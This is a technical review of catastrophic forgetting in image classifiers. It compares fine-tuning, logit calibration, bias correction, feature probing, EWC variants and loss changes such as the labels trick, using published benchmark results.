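A network can retain what it learned about a class even when other classes outscore it. The best evidence for this comes from a slightly different problem, which Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) study in *Holistic Transfer*. They adapt a classifier that already recognises many classes to a new kind of image, using examples of only some of those classes and without the original training data. The adapted network must recognise all the classes in the new kind of image. For instance, a wildlife camera in a new location photographs whichever animals pass in the first months, but other species arrive later. A biologist who fine-tunes a general classifier on harmless plants may find that it calls similar-looking toxic ones harmless.

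Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the classes in the new data but drastically reduced it on the absent ones, a loss that Tu and colleagues regarded as catastrophic forgetting. Updating only the network's normalisation layers, which adjust the scale of its internal signals, helped little. Their method trains separately on several subsets of the available classes, for a few steps each, and averages the resulting changes. Each run drifts towards its own classes, and averaging cancels some of that drift while keeping the adaptation to the new style, which all the runs share.

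Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, then looked for the part of the network that fine-tuning had damaged. They used three groups of datasets:

- ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S contain paintings, cartoons and sketches of ImageNet classes. The network had trained on photographs of all 1,000 classes, and fine-tuning used half of the classes in each dataset.
- Office-Home has 65 kinds of object in four visual styles. The network learned all 65 in one style, and fine-tuning used 30 of them in another.
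- VTAB is a collection of varied image datasets, of which they used eight. Fine-tuning started from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and used about half of the classes in each dataset.

In one example, accuracy on the absent classes fell from about 23% to 3%, while accuracy on the fine-tuned classes rose by roughly 60 points.

Mai and colleagues used a nearest-class-mean classifier to test the features separately from the output layer. It averages the features of some held-out images of each class, then assigns a test image to the class with the closest average. The held-out images came from the new domain and included the absent classes. A real user would not have those images, so the classifier is useful for measuring the features but not as a remedy.

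By this measure, fine-tuning generally improved the features. On the two ImageNet variants, nearest-mean accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5% with every class available as an answer. On Office-Home it rose from 73.7% to 75.8%. The accuracy of the network's own output layer on the absent classes fell by 15 to 40 points. Nearest-mean accuracy did fall from 92.1% to 88.5% on a dataset of flowers, and it dropped slightly on a few others.

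The network could also still tell the absent classes from one another. On ImageNet-S, its accuracy on these classes fell from 23.4% to 5.3% when it chose among all 1,000 classes, but rose from 29.6% to 55.2% when it chose among only the 500 absent ones. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the within-stage probability improved while the stage probability fell sharply.

The absent classes kept their relative positions because every training image pushes all their logits down. Their output weights therefore move in nearly the same direction, away from the features of the training images. Mai and colleagues found that on images from absent classes, the logit of the correct class fell along with that of the highest-scoring other absent class, and the gap between them remained.

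For the improvement in the features, they offer a preliminary explanation based on a two-layer linear network with features z = Ux. One training step on a batch of N images changes the features of any other image x as follows:

z ← z − (η/N) Σᵢ (∂L/∂zᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

Here η is the learning rate, and xᵢ · x measures how similar training image i is to x. So the features of x shift in much the same way as those of the training images it resembles. For example, training on sketches of buses shifts the features of a truck sketch in much the same way as those of the buses. If the change from photographs to sketches affects similar classes in similar ways, the truck's features improve even though the training data contain no trucks.

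Freezing the output layer made the features worse. On the ImageNet variants, nearest-mean accuracy on absent classes was 36.3%, compared with 50.5% under ordinary fine-tuning. On Office-Home it fell to 69.5%, below the original network's accuracy. Mai and colleagues suggest that training still has to lower the logits of absent classes, and that with fixed output weights it can do so only by distorting the features. A consolidation penalty that holds the old output weights firmly could also distort the features.

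### One constant for the absent classes

If the logits of the absent classes keep their order and are only too low, adding the same number γ to all of them should let the network predict those classes again. The network then predicts the class with the highest adjusted logit. γ is hard to choose without any images of the absent classes, and Mai and colleagues tried two ways.

The first calculates γ from the gap between the two groups' logits. Before fine-tuning, the logits of wrong answers are about equally high for both groups of classes. Afterwards they are higher for the fine-tuned classes. For each training image, the gap is the average logit of the fine-tuned classes other than the correct one, minus the average logit of the absent classes. The average gap over all the images is γ.

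The other way to choose γ is to do trial runs on the available classes. In each run, one splits these classes into two groups, fine-tunes the original network on one group, and finds the γ that balances accuracy on the two. After three runs with different splits, one applies the chosen γ to the network trained on all the available classes.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on new-domain test images, averaged within each group of datasets. The "best constant" is chosen using the test images themselves, so its accuracy is the highest this correction could achieve.

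| Network | ImageNet-R/S: all classes | ImageNet-R/S: absent | VTAB: all classes | VTAB: absent | Office-Home: all classes | Office-Home: absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.6 | 23.8 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 63.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 43.3 | 3.5 | 62.8 | 39.1 | 53.5 | 22.4 |
| Method of Tu and colleagues | 47.5 | 23.1 | 63.8 | 43.5 | 72.0 | 66.6 |
| Fine-tuned, constant from logit gap | 55.9 | 30.5 | 66.8 | 48.2 | 65.0 | 44.9 |
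| Fine-tuned, constant from rehearsal | 57.1 | 54.0 | 57.4 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuned, best constant | 60.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 | 62.8 | 72.7 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 71.1 | 69.8 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

On all three benchmarks, the best constant raises accuracy on the absent classes above its level before fine-tuning. The practical rules for choosing the constant are less reliable. The logit gap gives too small a constant on Office-Home, where it recovers only about half of the lost accuracy. The rehearsal gives too large a constant on VTAB, where accuracy on the fine-tuned classes drops from 86.4% to 47.1% and overall accuracy falls below that of the uncorrected network. Even with the best constant, the network is 9 to 11 points less accurate than one fine-tuned on all the classes, so a constant doesn't fully make up for the missing examples.

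Adding a constant γ to the logits of the absent classes works like a threshold. The network picks an absent class when the highest logit among the fine-tuned classes exceeds the highest among the absent ones by less than γ. If this difference is 4, 5 and 6 for three images from absent classes and 8, 9 and 10 for three from fine-tuned classes, then γ = 7 assigns all six to the correct group. If the two sets of differences overlap, every choice of γ gets some images wrong. Calibration can therefore correct a bias shared by all images, but the network must still be able to tell the two groups apart.

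Longer output weights cause only part of the bias. The weights of the fine-tuned classes grew much more during fine-tuning than those of the absent classes, but using a classifier that ignores weight length raised accuracy on the absent classes only from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet variants and from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home. The directions of the weights had also changed.

All of these results used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. To test whether the optimiser mattered, Mai and colleagues repeated the Office-Home experiment with six optimisers, four learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. They scored each network over the whole range of γ, so the score did not depend on one chosen value. Gradient descent with momentum did well at nearly every setting. Adam and other adaptive optimisers did noticeably worse when the settings were unsuitable, but about as well when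 the learning rate and weight decay were small, so the features survive fine-tuning more reliably under those conditions.

When the fine-tuned classes were all dogs or all mammals, and the absent ones included televisions and trucks, fine-tuning still improved on the original network, but by less than with a random split. The gains were also smaller with very few fine-tuned classes, especially on Office-Home.

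### Bias correction with a few old images

Class-incremental researchers had found a similar bias five years earlier. In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100 in five stages of 20 classes. They kept 2,000 old images for later stages and trained the network to reproduce its previous version's outputs for the old classes. Accuracy after the last stage was 40.3%. They then froze the features and retrained only the output layer on all the training images from all five stages, which an incremental learner would not have. Accuracy rose to 60.9%, so about 20 points of the lost accuracy came from the output layer.

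Their method, BiC (for "bias correction"), leaves the old logits alone and adjusts the new ones with two numbers that all the new classes share:

qₖ = oₖ for old classes, and qₖ = αoₖ + β for new classes

Here oₖ is the original logit. After the main training, the method freezes the whole network and fits α and β by cross-entropy on a small held-out set of images. With α at 1, this is equivalent to the correction Mai and colleagues use, because lowering the new logits by some amount has the same effect as raising the old ones by the same amount.

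Fitting β requires the old images. For one image, the slope of the loss with respect to β is the total probability of the new classes, minus 1 if the image belongs to a new class. The slope is always negative on new images, so training on them alone would raise β without limit and make the bias worse. Old images have a positive slope, so when the set contains both kinds, β settles where the average probability of the new classes equals the share of new images.

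The network must also not train on the held-back images. It fits its few stored old images closely, so their features are bunched more tightly than those of other images of the old classes, and measuring the bias on trained images would underestimate it. Fitting the two parameters takes little data. In the last stage, the network had 2,000 stored images, or 25 for each of the 80 old classes, and Wu and colleagues got the best results by holding back a tenth of them, two or three per class. Holding back four-tenths reduced final accuracy from 56.7% to 51.2%, because fewer old images were left for training the features.

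BiC reached 56.7%, about 4 points below the network with the fully retrained output layer. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, learned in ten stages, it finished 16 points below a network trained on all the classes at once. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between the network with the retrained output layer and the one trained on all the classes at once to the features.

*Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) studies learners that store no old images. Average scores differ between classes from different stages, so it gives each stage its own pair of parameters to correct the difference. Fitting these parameters usually requires images of both old and new classes. Mai and colleagues did not need both because their original network had learned all the classes together, which gave them a balanced starting point. In class-incremental learning, the old and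 new outputs have never been balanced on real images of both, so there is no earlier balanced state to restore.

### Features that fade or never form

Retraining only the output layer on frozen features, as Wu and colleagues did, is called linear probing. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures forgetting in the features as the drop in a probe's accuracy on a stage's images between the end of that stage and a later point. Each probe is trained on the original data, so its accuracy shows what someone with the old images could recover, not what the network can do without them. Detecting overlap between classes from different stages requires a probe that covers all the classes rather than only those of one stage.

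Cha, Kwak and colleagues (2022) ran such probes in *Towards More Objective Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning*. They trained an 18-layer network on 100 ImageNet classes, in ten stages of ten classes each, and every method stored a small set of old images. The table gives accuracy in per cent over all 100 classes after the last stage. The nearest-neighbour test labels an image using the 20 training images with the most similar features. PODNet, SSIL and AFC are newer methods that limit how much the network changes and use output layers designed to reduce bias.

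| Method | Network's own output layer | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 37.2 | 56.1 | 52.0 |
| Memory aware synapses | 36.5 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| BiC | 44.6 | 61.6 | 56.4 |
| PODNet | 50.7 | 53.4 | 40.3 |
| SSIL | 53.1 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| AFC | 54.9 | 55.7 | 49.3 |
| Joint training | 75.6 | 74.3 | 69.6 |

Fine-tuning finished 38 points below joint training. Training a new output layer on its features recovered 19 of those points, so about half of the loss was in the output layer and half in the features. The newer methods were far more accurate than fine-tuning even though their features were slightly worse than its features, so they gained by using the features better. AFC was already within a point of the accuracy that a new output layer reached on its features, so correcting its output layer further could not help much.

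Memory aware synapses, the one consolidation method in the table, produced better features than fine-tuning but slightly lower accuracy. In a second experiment, the first stage had 50 classes and each of the ten later stages had five. Fine-tuning's probe accuracy fell from 61.2% after the first stage to 56.1% at the end, while memory aware synapses went from 60.6% to 61.1%. The table lists the same final figures for the nearest-neighbour test, so one of the columns may be a copying error. The penalty appears to have preserved the features, but accuracy was only 38.0%, compared with 37.0% for fine-tuning.

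High probe accuracy can make features look more durable than they are. Hess (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, notes that a stage's classes may be partly separable before the network trains on them, using features from other stages. Suppose a probe for those classes scores 50% before the stage, 60% just after it and 51% later. The drop is only 9 points, but the network has lost nine-tenths of what the stage added. Hess finds that forgetting in the features, measured against what the stage added, tends to be as catastrophic as forgetting in the outputs, and that it slows the build-up of good general features.

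Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, distinguish shallow forgetting, a loss that a linear probe can recover, from deep forgetting, a loss in the features themselves. They trained networks on ten-stage versions of three image datasets. The gap between the two kinds of forgetting was much wider when all stages shared an output layer than when each had its own.

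They also describe what happens to the features of old classes when a network stores no old images. Late in training, the output layer uses only the directions in feature space that separate the current classes. Soon after a new stage begins, the average features of the old classes have almost no component in those directions, just like those of classes the network has never seen. The rest of each average lies in directions that the output layer ignores. Training on the new classes changes this remainder only through weight decay, which shrinks it by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is now the strength of weight decay. With their CIFAR-100 learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, halving the remainder would take about 69,000 steps. The old classes can therefore stay partly separable for a long time, although growth in the new classes' features also blurs them. The theory assumes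 that each stage trains to convergence and does not cover the rapid changes at the start.

Masip and colleagues give a more detailed list of what can happen to a single feature. It can fade, start to overlap with other features, or survive intact while later layers no longer use it correctly. Changing only the later layers could fully restore the old class only in the last case.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a network forget a class on purpose, has produced a related result. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. Several reduced accuracy on the chosen class to zero, yet a linear probe could still recognise the class well. Zero accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network has lost a class, even when the aim was to erase it.

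These results are compatible with the claim by Lesort and colleagues that a network may never learn the features that tell old classes from new ones. Those features are then missing, not damaged, and images of an old and a new class may land in the same region of feature space, where no output layer could separate them. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from forgetting. To isolate it, the paper trains a linear probe on the frozen features of an ensemble that keeps everything it learned in every stage. If the probe still does worse than joint training, this suggests that the gap comes from classes the network never saw together.

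This largely reconciles the evidence on class-incremental methods with the results of Mai and colleagues. Their networks had already trained on all the classes together, so the features that separate a truck from a dog existed before fine-tuning began. Fine-tuning was also gentle, and it moved the network to a new style in which accuracy could improve even on the old classes. Lanzillotta and colleagues also found almost no deep forgetting in pretrained networks, whose broad training had probably already supplied many of the necessary features. When a small network learns only the digits 0 to 4 from scratch, nothing in its training encourages a feature that separates a 4 from a 9.

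## Tests of repairs that use no earlier examples

Each suspected cause of the collapse suggests a repair. If EWC fails because its estimate of which weights matter is poor, a better importance measure should help. If training on new images causes the collapse by pushing the old outputs down, changing the loss to remove that push should help. A repair that brought a network close to the accuracy of joint training without any old images would identify the main cause. The repairs below fall well short of that accuracy when the network starts from scratch and learns a few classes at a time, but some recover much more of the lost accuracy than others.

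### Importance that vanishes with confidence

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, argue that EWC underestimates the importance of exactly the weights a network has learned to rely on. Their analysis covers the output layer. The loss on one image has a slope of (pₖ − yₖ) · h with respect to the weight that connects a feature of size h to the output for class k. Squaring the slope and averaging gives the weight's importance:

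Fₖ = average over images of (pₖ − yₖ)² · h²

By the end of a stage, the network usually gives the correct class of a training image a probability close to 1 and every other class a probability close to 0, so pₖ − yₖ is close to zero for all classes. If the correct class has a probability of 0.6, its factor (pₖ − yₖ)² is 0.16, but at 0.99 it is 0.0001. The better the network has learned a class, the less EWC protects the weights used to recognize it. Earlier layers have the same problem, because their gradients are computed from the same differences.

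This formula uses only the correct class of each image. EWC's original definition averages over all classes in proportion to the network's probabilities, which replaces the factor with pₖ(1 − pₖ). At a probability of 0.99, this new factor is 0.0099, about a hundred times larger than the one it replaces. Both factors approach zero as the network becomes certain, but the new one does so more slowly.

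Memory aware synapses avoids the problem because it doesn't use probabilities. In Liu and Chang's analysis, the importance it gives an output weight is proportional to |zₖ|, the absolute value of the logit. A large negative logit therefore makes a weight as important as an equally large positive one would, although the negative logit has almost no effect on the probabilities. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection, since holding such weights in place restricts new learning and preserves nothing useful.

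Their repair, EWC-DR (for "done right"), changes one step of EWC. When it calculates importance, it reverses the sign of every logit before applying softmax. Training on the new stage and prediction still use the ordinary logits. With c for the correct class, the loss used to measure importance becomes

L̃ = z_c + log Σⱼ exp(−zⱼ)

and the factor becomes (yₖ − p̃ₖ)², where p̃ₖ is the probability that class k gets from the reversed logits. A confident network gives the correct class the highest logit, so reversal gives that class the lowest probability. Its factor is then close to 1.

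The table compares the three measures for one image with logits of 5, 0 and −5, leaving out the size of the feature.

| Measure | Correct class (logit 5) | Wrong class (logit 0) | Wrong class (logit −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, (pₖ − yₖ)² | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | about 0 |
| Memory aware synapses, \|zₖ\| divided by the length of the logit vector | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| EWC-DR, (yₖ − p̃ₖ)² | 1.00 | 0.000045 | 0.99 |

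Reversal restores the importance of the correct class, but in this example it also protects the output at −5, which is the fault Liu and Chang find in memory aware synapses. They argue that the reversed probabilities of the wrong classes stay small. But those probabilities must add up to almost 1, so they are all small only when many wrong classes have similar logits. When one logit lies far below the others, L̃ is roughly the gap between the correct logit and the lowest one, whereas whether the network labels the image correctly depends on the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one.

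Liu and Chang's own measurements hint at the same weakness. Using CIFAR-100 training images of class 2, they added up the importance of each class's output weights and reported the totals for five classes. EWC's total was 0.219 for class 2 and 0.136 for class 3, which suggests that class 3 was the one most likely to be confused with class 2 among those listed. EWC-DR's total was 41.38 for class 2 but only 2.51 for class 3, the lowest of the five.

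EWC-DR's total importance for class 2 is about 190 times EWC's. This difference in scale alone shouldn't matter, because the experimenter multiplies every importance by λ and can choose a λ 190 times larger for EWC. Relative sizes do matter, and they changed less on these images. Class 2 had 56% of the total over the five classes under EWC, 62% under EWC-DR and 33% under memory aware synapses.

Part of EWC's disadvantage in these experiments may come from a λ that was too small. Liu and Chang report a search over λ for EWC-DR, which did best between 10,000 and 20,000, but report none for EWC. They also built on PyCIL, one of two libraries in which van de Ven found the crudest calculation of the Fisher information. The crudest calculation needs a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation does. The exact calculation still did better when van de Ven tuned λ for each version. On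 split CIFAR-10 with the stage label, it scored 84.9% and the crudest version 83.4%, a difference that van de Ven calls substantial, though both were far above the 69.5% of an unprotected network. The choice of λ can't fully explain EWC's poor results, since van de Ven and Tolias searched a wide range of λ on class-incremental digits and never got EWC above 20%.

### Results with large and small first stages

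Liu and Chang trained an 18-layer network from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes, with no stored images. In some sequences the first stage held 40 or 50 classes, and in others all stages were the same size. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The third column gives the highest score a network could get if it recognised only the last stage's classes. The fourth gives the share of class pairs that appear in the same stage, so that training compares them directly.

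| First stage | Later stages | Last stage's share of classes | Pairs of classes that share a stage | EWC | Memory aware synapses | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 classes | 5 of 10 classes | 10 | 29 | 11.4 | 21.1 | 66.2 |
| 50 classes | 10 of 5 classes | 5 | 27 | 5.8 | 13.7 | 58.9 |
| 40 classes | 20 of 3 classes | 3 | 17 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 43.4 |
| 20 classes | 4 of 20 classes | 20 | 19 | 20.8 | 45.3 | 54.8 |
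| 10 classes | 9 of 10 classes | 10 | 9 | 10.6 | 24.4 | 35.0 |
| 5 classes | 19 of 5 classes | 5 | 4 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 17.2 |

EWC's scores are within two points of the last stage's share of the classes in every row, which is what we would expect if the network could recognise only those classes. EWC-DR does far better. With 50 classes in the first stage and ten later stages, it reaches 58.9%, compared with 5.8% for EWC. Preserving the first stage can't fully explain this score, because even a network that recognised every test image from the first 50 classes would need to label about 18% of the images from later classes correctly to reach it.

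The gains are much smaller when every stage has the same number of classes. After 20 such stages, EWC-DR reaches 17.2% accuracy and EWC 5.3%. The pattern is similar on the other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. When the first stage covers half the classes and ten stages follow, EWC-DR raises accuracy over EWC from 11.5% to 44.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 7.0% to 31.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. With 20 equal stages, it raises accuracy from 5.5% to 18.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.3% to 12.1% on Tiny-ImageNet.

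A large first stage gives the network a broad set of features before any forgetting can occur, so the network needs to change less later. *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning* (2024) calls a sequence with a large first stage a warm start and one without it a cold start. It also points out that losing plasticity, the ability to learn new material, does less harm to the final result after a warm start. Honda (2025), in *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning*, adds that methods which freeze the feature extractor after the first stage do well with a warm start but struggle with a cold one. Honda also used a learning rate ten times smaller for the later stages of warm-start sequences.

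The other contribution is class coverage. When a stage holds half the classes, ordinary training compares all of those classes with one another, and a method only has to preserve the result. In the table, EWC-DR's accuracy falls in the same order as the share of class pairs that appear together in a stage, and the order is nearly the same on CIFAR-100. The size of the first stage and the number of stages change along with that share, so the pattern can't isolate the effect of the missing comparisons, but it is what one would expect if they limited accuracy.

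After a warm start, freezing the features achieves much of what a penalty does. Liu and Chang compare EWC-DR with FeTrIL, which freezes the feature extractor and fits a new classifier using stored class averages. On CIFAR-100, with half the classes in the first stage and the rest spread over ten later stages, FeTrIL's accuracy averaged over all stages is 65.2% and EWC-DR's is 62.1%. This average includes the first stage, so it is higher than final accuracy. EWC-DR beats iCaRL, an early replay method that stores 20 images per class and averages 54.2%. With 20 equal stages, FeTrIL falls to 43.2% and EWC-DR to 35.3%. Liu and Chang describe EWC-DR as a competitive baseline and "not intended to be state-of-the-art".

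Their tables leave out joint training. Cha and colleagues, who also trained an 18-layer network on 100 ImageNet classes, measured 75.6% accuracy for it. EWC-DR scores about 17 points lower when the network learns half the classes first and the rest in ten later stages, 41 points lower with ten equal stages, and 58 points lower with 20. These gaps are approximate because the two groups may have used different classes and training settings.

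The experiments support a limited version of Liu and Chang's diagnosis. EWC as usually run protects too little, and stronger protection of better-chosen weights preserves much more. But EWC-DR still uses a fixed quadratic penalty, so it can't correct a new class's output when it rises on old images.

### Correcting the gradient for each image

de Haan and colleagues start from a different diagnosis. They had shown that a penalty adds the same vector to the gradient of every image, while the interference from the shared softmax differs from image to image. Their method, Equilibrium Fisher Control, therefore acts on the activity of the network's neurons while it processes each image, before any weight changes. It works as follows.

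1. After the old stage, the method stores each weight's value and its diagonal Fisher information, just as EWC does.
2. For each new image, it calculates a preservation signal γ for every neuron. It takes the pull that EWC would exert on each incoming weight, multiplies it by the activity arriving through that weight, and adds up the products. Weights that carry no activity for this image contribute nothing.
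3. A feedback controller compares the network's output with the correct answer and sends each neuron a learning signal ψ. The two signals together multiply the neuron's activity by exp(ψ + γ).
4. The activities and the learning signals keep adjusting to each other until they settle. The controller seeks the weakest learning signals that still produce the right answer, so it favours neurons that meet little opposition.
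5. The weights then change so that the network's ordinary calculation comes closer to the settled activity.

Suppose a neuron has a learning signal of 0.3 and no preservation signal. Its activity rises by a factor of exp(0.3), or 1.35, and its weights change in proportion to the excess over 1, which is 0.35. If a preservation signal of −0.2 opposes the learning signal, the factor is exp(0.1), or 1.11, and the excess is 0.11, so the weights change less than a third as much. For another image, which activates different weights, the same neuron may have no opposing preservation signal.

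For small weight changes, de Haan and colleagues derive that the result is approximately

Δw ≈ −η F̃⁻¹ ∇L_B

where η is the learning rate, ∇L_B is the gradient on the new image, and F̃ approximates the full Fisher matrix of the old stage. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the parts of the gradient that would disturb the old outputs and leaves the rest largely intact. EWC instead adds its correction to the gradient, so it can't treat the two parts differently. The method stores only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, and the interactions between weights come from the way signals spread through the network.

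In a network small enough for the full matrix to be calculated, the loss on the old stage rose about as much as with a full-matrix penalty, but accuracy on that stage fell less. The loss over all classes kept converging, whereas with every penalty it eventually began to rise.

On the standard benchmarks without a stage label, the method scored 51.4% on split MNIST, 50.2% on split CIFAR-10 and 8.8% on split Tiny-ImageNet. The penalties had scored near 20% on the first two and below 5% on the third, and joint training had reached 98%, 92% and 60%. The standard deviation over five runs was about 5 points on split MNIST and 7 on split CIFAR-10. Still, a score of 51.4% on split MNIST means that the network recognised at least 39% of the images of the first eight digits, even if it got every image of the last two right.

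Networks trained with the penalties nearly always misclassified images as belonging to the latest classes, whereas those trained with Equilibrium Fisher Control also mistook images for earlier classes. Filtering the gradient removed much of the bias towards new classes, but some confusion remained, as one would expect when no step trains the network to tell an old image from a new class. On Tiny-ImageNet, the method was also nearly as weak as the penalties at telling apart the classes within a stage, with 37.2% accuracy when given the stage label.

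The method also needs a lot of computation, because every learning step repeats forward and feedback passes until the activity settles. De Haan and colleagues call the work a proof of principle and say that, for this reason, practical versions don't scale well to larger networks. Their benchmarks trained at most two hidden layers. The method also adds several settings to tune, including the strength of the preservation signal and the test for when activity has settled, and bad choices can make training slow or unstable. As in EWC, the stored Fisher values go out of date as the weights move.

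### Changing the loss

Leaving the old outputs out of the softmax is a simpler way to stop new images from pushing them down. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (Zeno, Golan and colleagues, 2018) calls this the labels trick. If a batch contains only images of 3s and 4s, the loss uses only the logits for 3 and 4. This requires no extra information, because the labels in the batch already show which classes the stage contains. At test time, the network still chooses among all the classes.

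In the earlier example, one old and one new image both start with logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0. The trick restricts the softmax to classes 3 and 4, so class 3 gets a probability of 0.5 on the new image. The slopes are −0.5 for class 3, 0.5 for class 4 and zero for the two old classes. The logit for class 1 therefore stays at 2 on both images, provided the features don't change.

The logit for class 3 still rises. It no longer needs to pass 2, because the loss only requires class 3 to beat class 4, but it keeps rising slowly because cross-entropy never reaches zero. Provided that any class 4 images in the batch share no features with these two, the network labels the new image correctly from about step 290 and mislabels the old one from about step 760. With the ordinary softmax, it got both right only between steps 15 and 21. The trick makes the interval in which both are right much longer, but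 also delays it, and the loss does not show when that interval begins or ends.

Zeno and colleagues tested the trick on class-incremental split MNIST, with four passes through the data per stage and ten runs. They took the figures for the usual loss from an earlier study with the same setup. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Usual loss | Labels trick |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, no penalty | 19.5 | 52.7 |
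| Adam, no penalty | 19.7 | 37.5 |
| EWC | 19.8 | 38.0 |
| Online EWC | 19.8 | 37.7 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 19.7 | 58.4 |
| Memory aware synapses | 19.5 | 60.4 |
| Joint training | 97.5 | – |

Most of the improvement comes from the loss, not the penalties. Plain gradient descent gains 33 points from the loss alone, and EWC with the trick does no better than Adam with the trick and no penalty. Synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses do help, finishing 6 to 8 points above plain gradient descent. Their penalties had no visible effect under the usual loss, which suggests that that loss's push on the old outputs had been hiding the effect.

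Freezing the old output weights is a milder change. The old outputs stay in the softmax, so training still pushes each new image to score higher on its own class than on any old one. Training can no longer lower an old logit through its output weights, but it can still do so by changing the features, and it can still raise the new outputs. This is why freezing gained only about 2 points in Masana and colleagues' tests and made the features worse in Mai and colleagues' experiments.

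Learning without Forgetting trains the old outputs to match soft targets, the probabilities predicted by a saved copy of the old network. If the copy gives an old class probability qₖ on a new image and the current network gives it pₖ, the gradient of this loss term with respect to that class's logit is pₖ − qₖ, instead of the pₖ of ordinary cross-entropy. Ordinary training therefore pushes the old logit down on every new image, while this term pushes it up whenever pₖ falls below qₖ.

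The version Honda describes uses two separate softmaxes, one over the new classes for the true labels and one over the old classes for the copy's outputs. The second preserves the gaps between the old classes' logits but not their overall level. Suppose the copy gives two old classes logits of 2 and 0 on a new image, and the current network gives them 1 and −1. Both pairs produce probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the loss on the old outputs is at its minimum even though both logits have dropped by 1 relative to the new ones.

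The table compares the changes. Its last column is the comparison that Lesort and colleagues identified as missing, and the entry is the same in every row.

| Loss on a new image | Push on the old outputs | Compares new images with old outputs | Compares old images with new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all classes | Always downwards | Yes | No |
| Softmax over all classes, old output weights frozen | Downwards, through the features only | Yes | No |
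| Softmax over the current stage's classes only | None | No | No |
| Learning without Forgetting with two softmaxes | Towards the saved copy's probabilities | No | No |

The labels trick removes a harmful push, but it also removes a useful comparison between new images and old outputs. Learning without Forgetting can partly replace the comparison with old images if some new images resemble old ones, which is why it did much better on CIFAR-100 than on digits in the experiments described earlier. *EFC++* (2025) addresses the remaining gap in a separate step. After training the features with a loss restricted to the current classes, it retrains the output layer on all classes, which requires stored statistics about the old ones.

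### How well the loss repairs transfer

The gains from the labels trick disappear on harder images. In *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, Smith, Tian and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 in ten stages of ten classes. They replaced the softmax with a sigmoid for each output, which turns each logit into a separate yes-or-no probability, a change they describe as nearly equivalent to the labels trick. Without other protection, the network scored 8.6%, no more than it could get by recognizing only the last stage's classes. They made 250 passes through the data per stage, while Zeno and colleagues made four. Training length may explain part of the difference, since the restricted softmax only postpones the damage in the worked example.

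Smith and colleagues then tested EWC while varying the loss and the use of a saved copy, separately and together. EWC with the usual softmax reached 7.3% accuracy. Adding the saved copy's targets left accuracy at 7.3%, and changing to sigmoids without those targets gave 7.7%. With both changes, accuracy rose to 22.7%.

The sigmoid probably matters because it depends on the value of each old logit, while a softmax over the old classes depends only on the differences between logits. In the example above, lowering a logit from 2 to 1 leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged if the other logit falls by the same amount, but it lowers the sigmoid from 0.88 to 0.73. Matching the copy's sigmoid outputs therefore pulls the logit back up to 2. This keeps the old outputs steady on new images, but it doesn't stop the new outputs from rising on old images.

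### Penalties on pretrained networks

Smith and colleagues say their results "disprove the common assumption that parameter regularization techniques fail" in class-incremental learning without stored examples. Their evidence comes from networks that used both sigmoids and the saved copy's targets. The team chose each method's settings on a short sequence of stages instead of the full one, which is closer to what a real learner could do. The table gives each method's final accuracy on ten-stage CIFAR-100, in per cent over three runs, for a network trained from scratch and one pretrained on ImageNet. L2 is the uniform penalty, which penalizes changes to every weight equally.

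| Method | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid outputs only | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| With the saved copy's targets | 25.2 | 26.6 |
| With the saved copy's targets and EWC | 22.7 | 31.1 |
| With the saved copy's targets and a uniform penalty | 21.6 | 35.6 |
| Joint training | 56.2 | 56.2 |

For a network that starts from scratch, the results don't support the claim. Adding EWC to the saved copy's targets reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. The penalty preserved old knowledge, since forgetting measured with the stage label fell from 27.2 to 7.8 points, but the network learned the new classes less well.

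Pretraining reverses the order of the two methods, with EWC adding 4.5 points and the uniform penalty adding 9. A pretrained network already has features that suit the new classes, so it can learn them with small changes to its weights, and a penalty on large changes does little to hinder learning. Smith and colleagues found that pretraining hardly affected how much the network forgot and mainly made new classes easier to learn under a penalty.

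The joint-training figure is identical in both columns, so it probably comes from the same network trained from scratch. Joint training from the pretrained weights would presumably score higher than 56.2%, in which case the gap of about 21 points between joint training and the best penalty is an underestimate.

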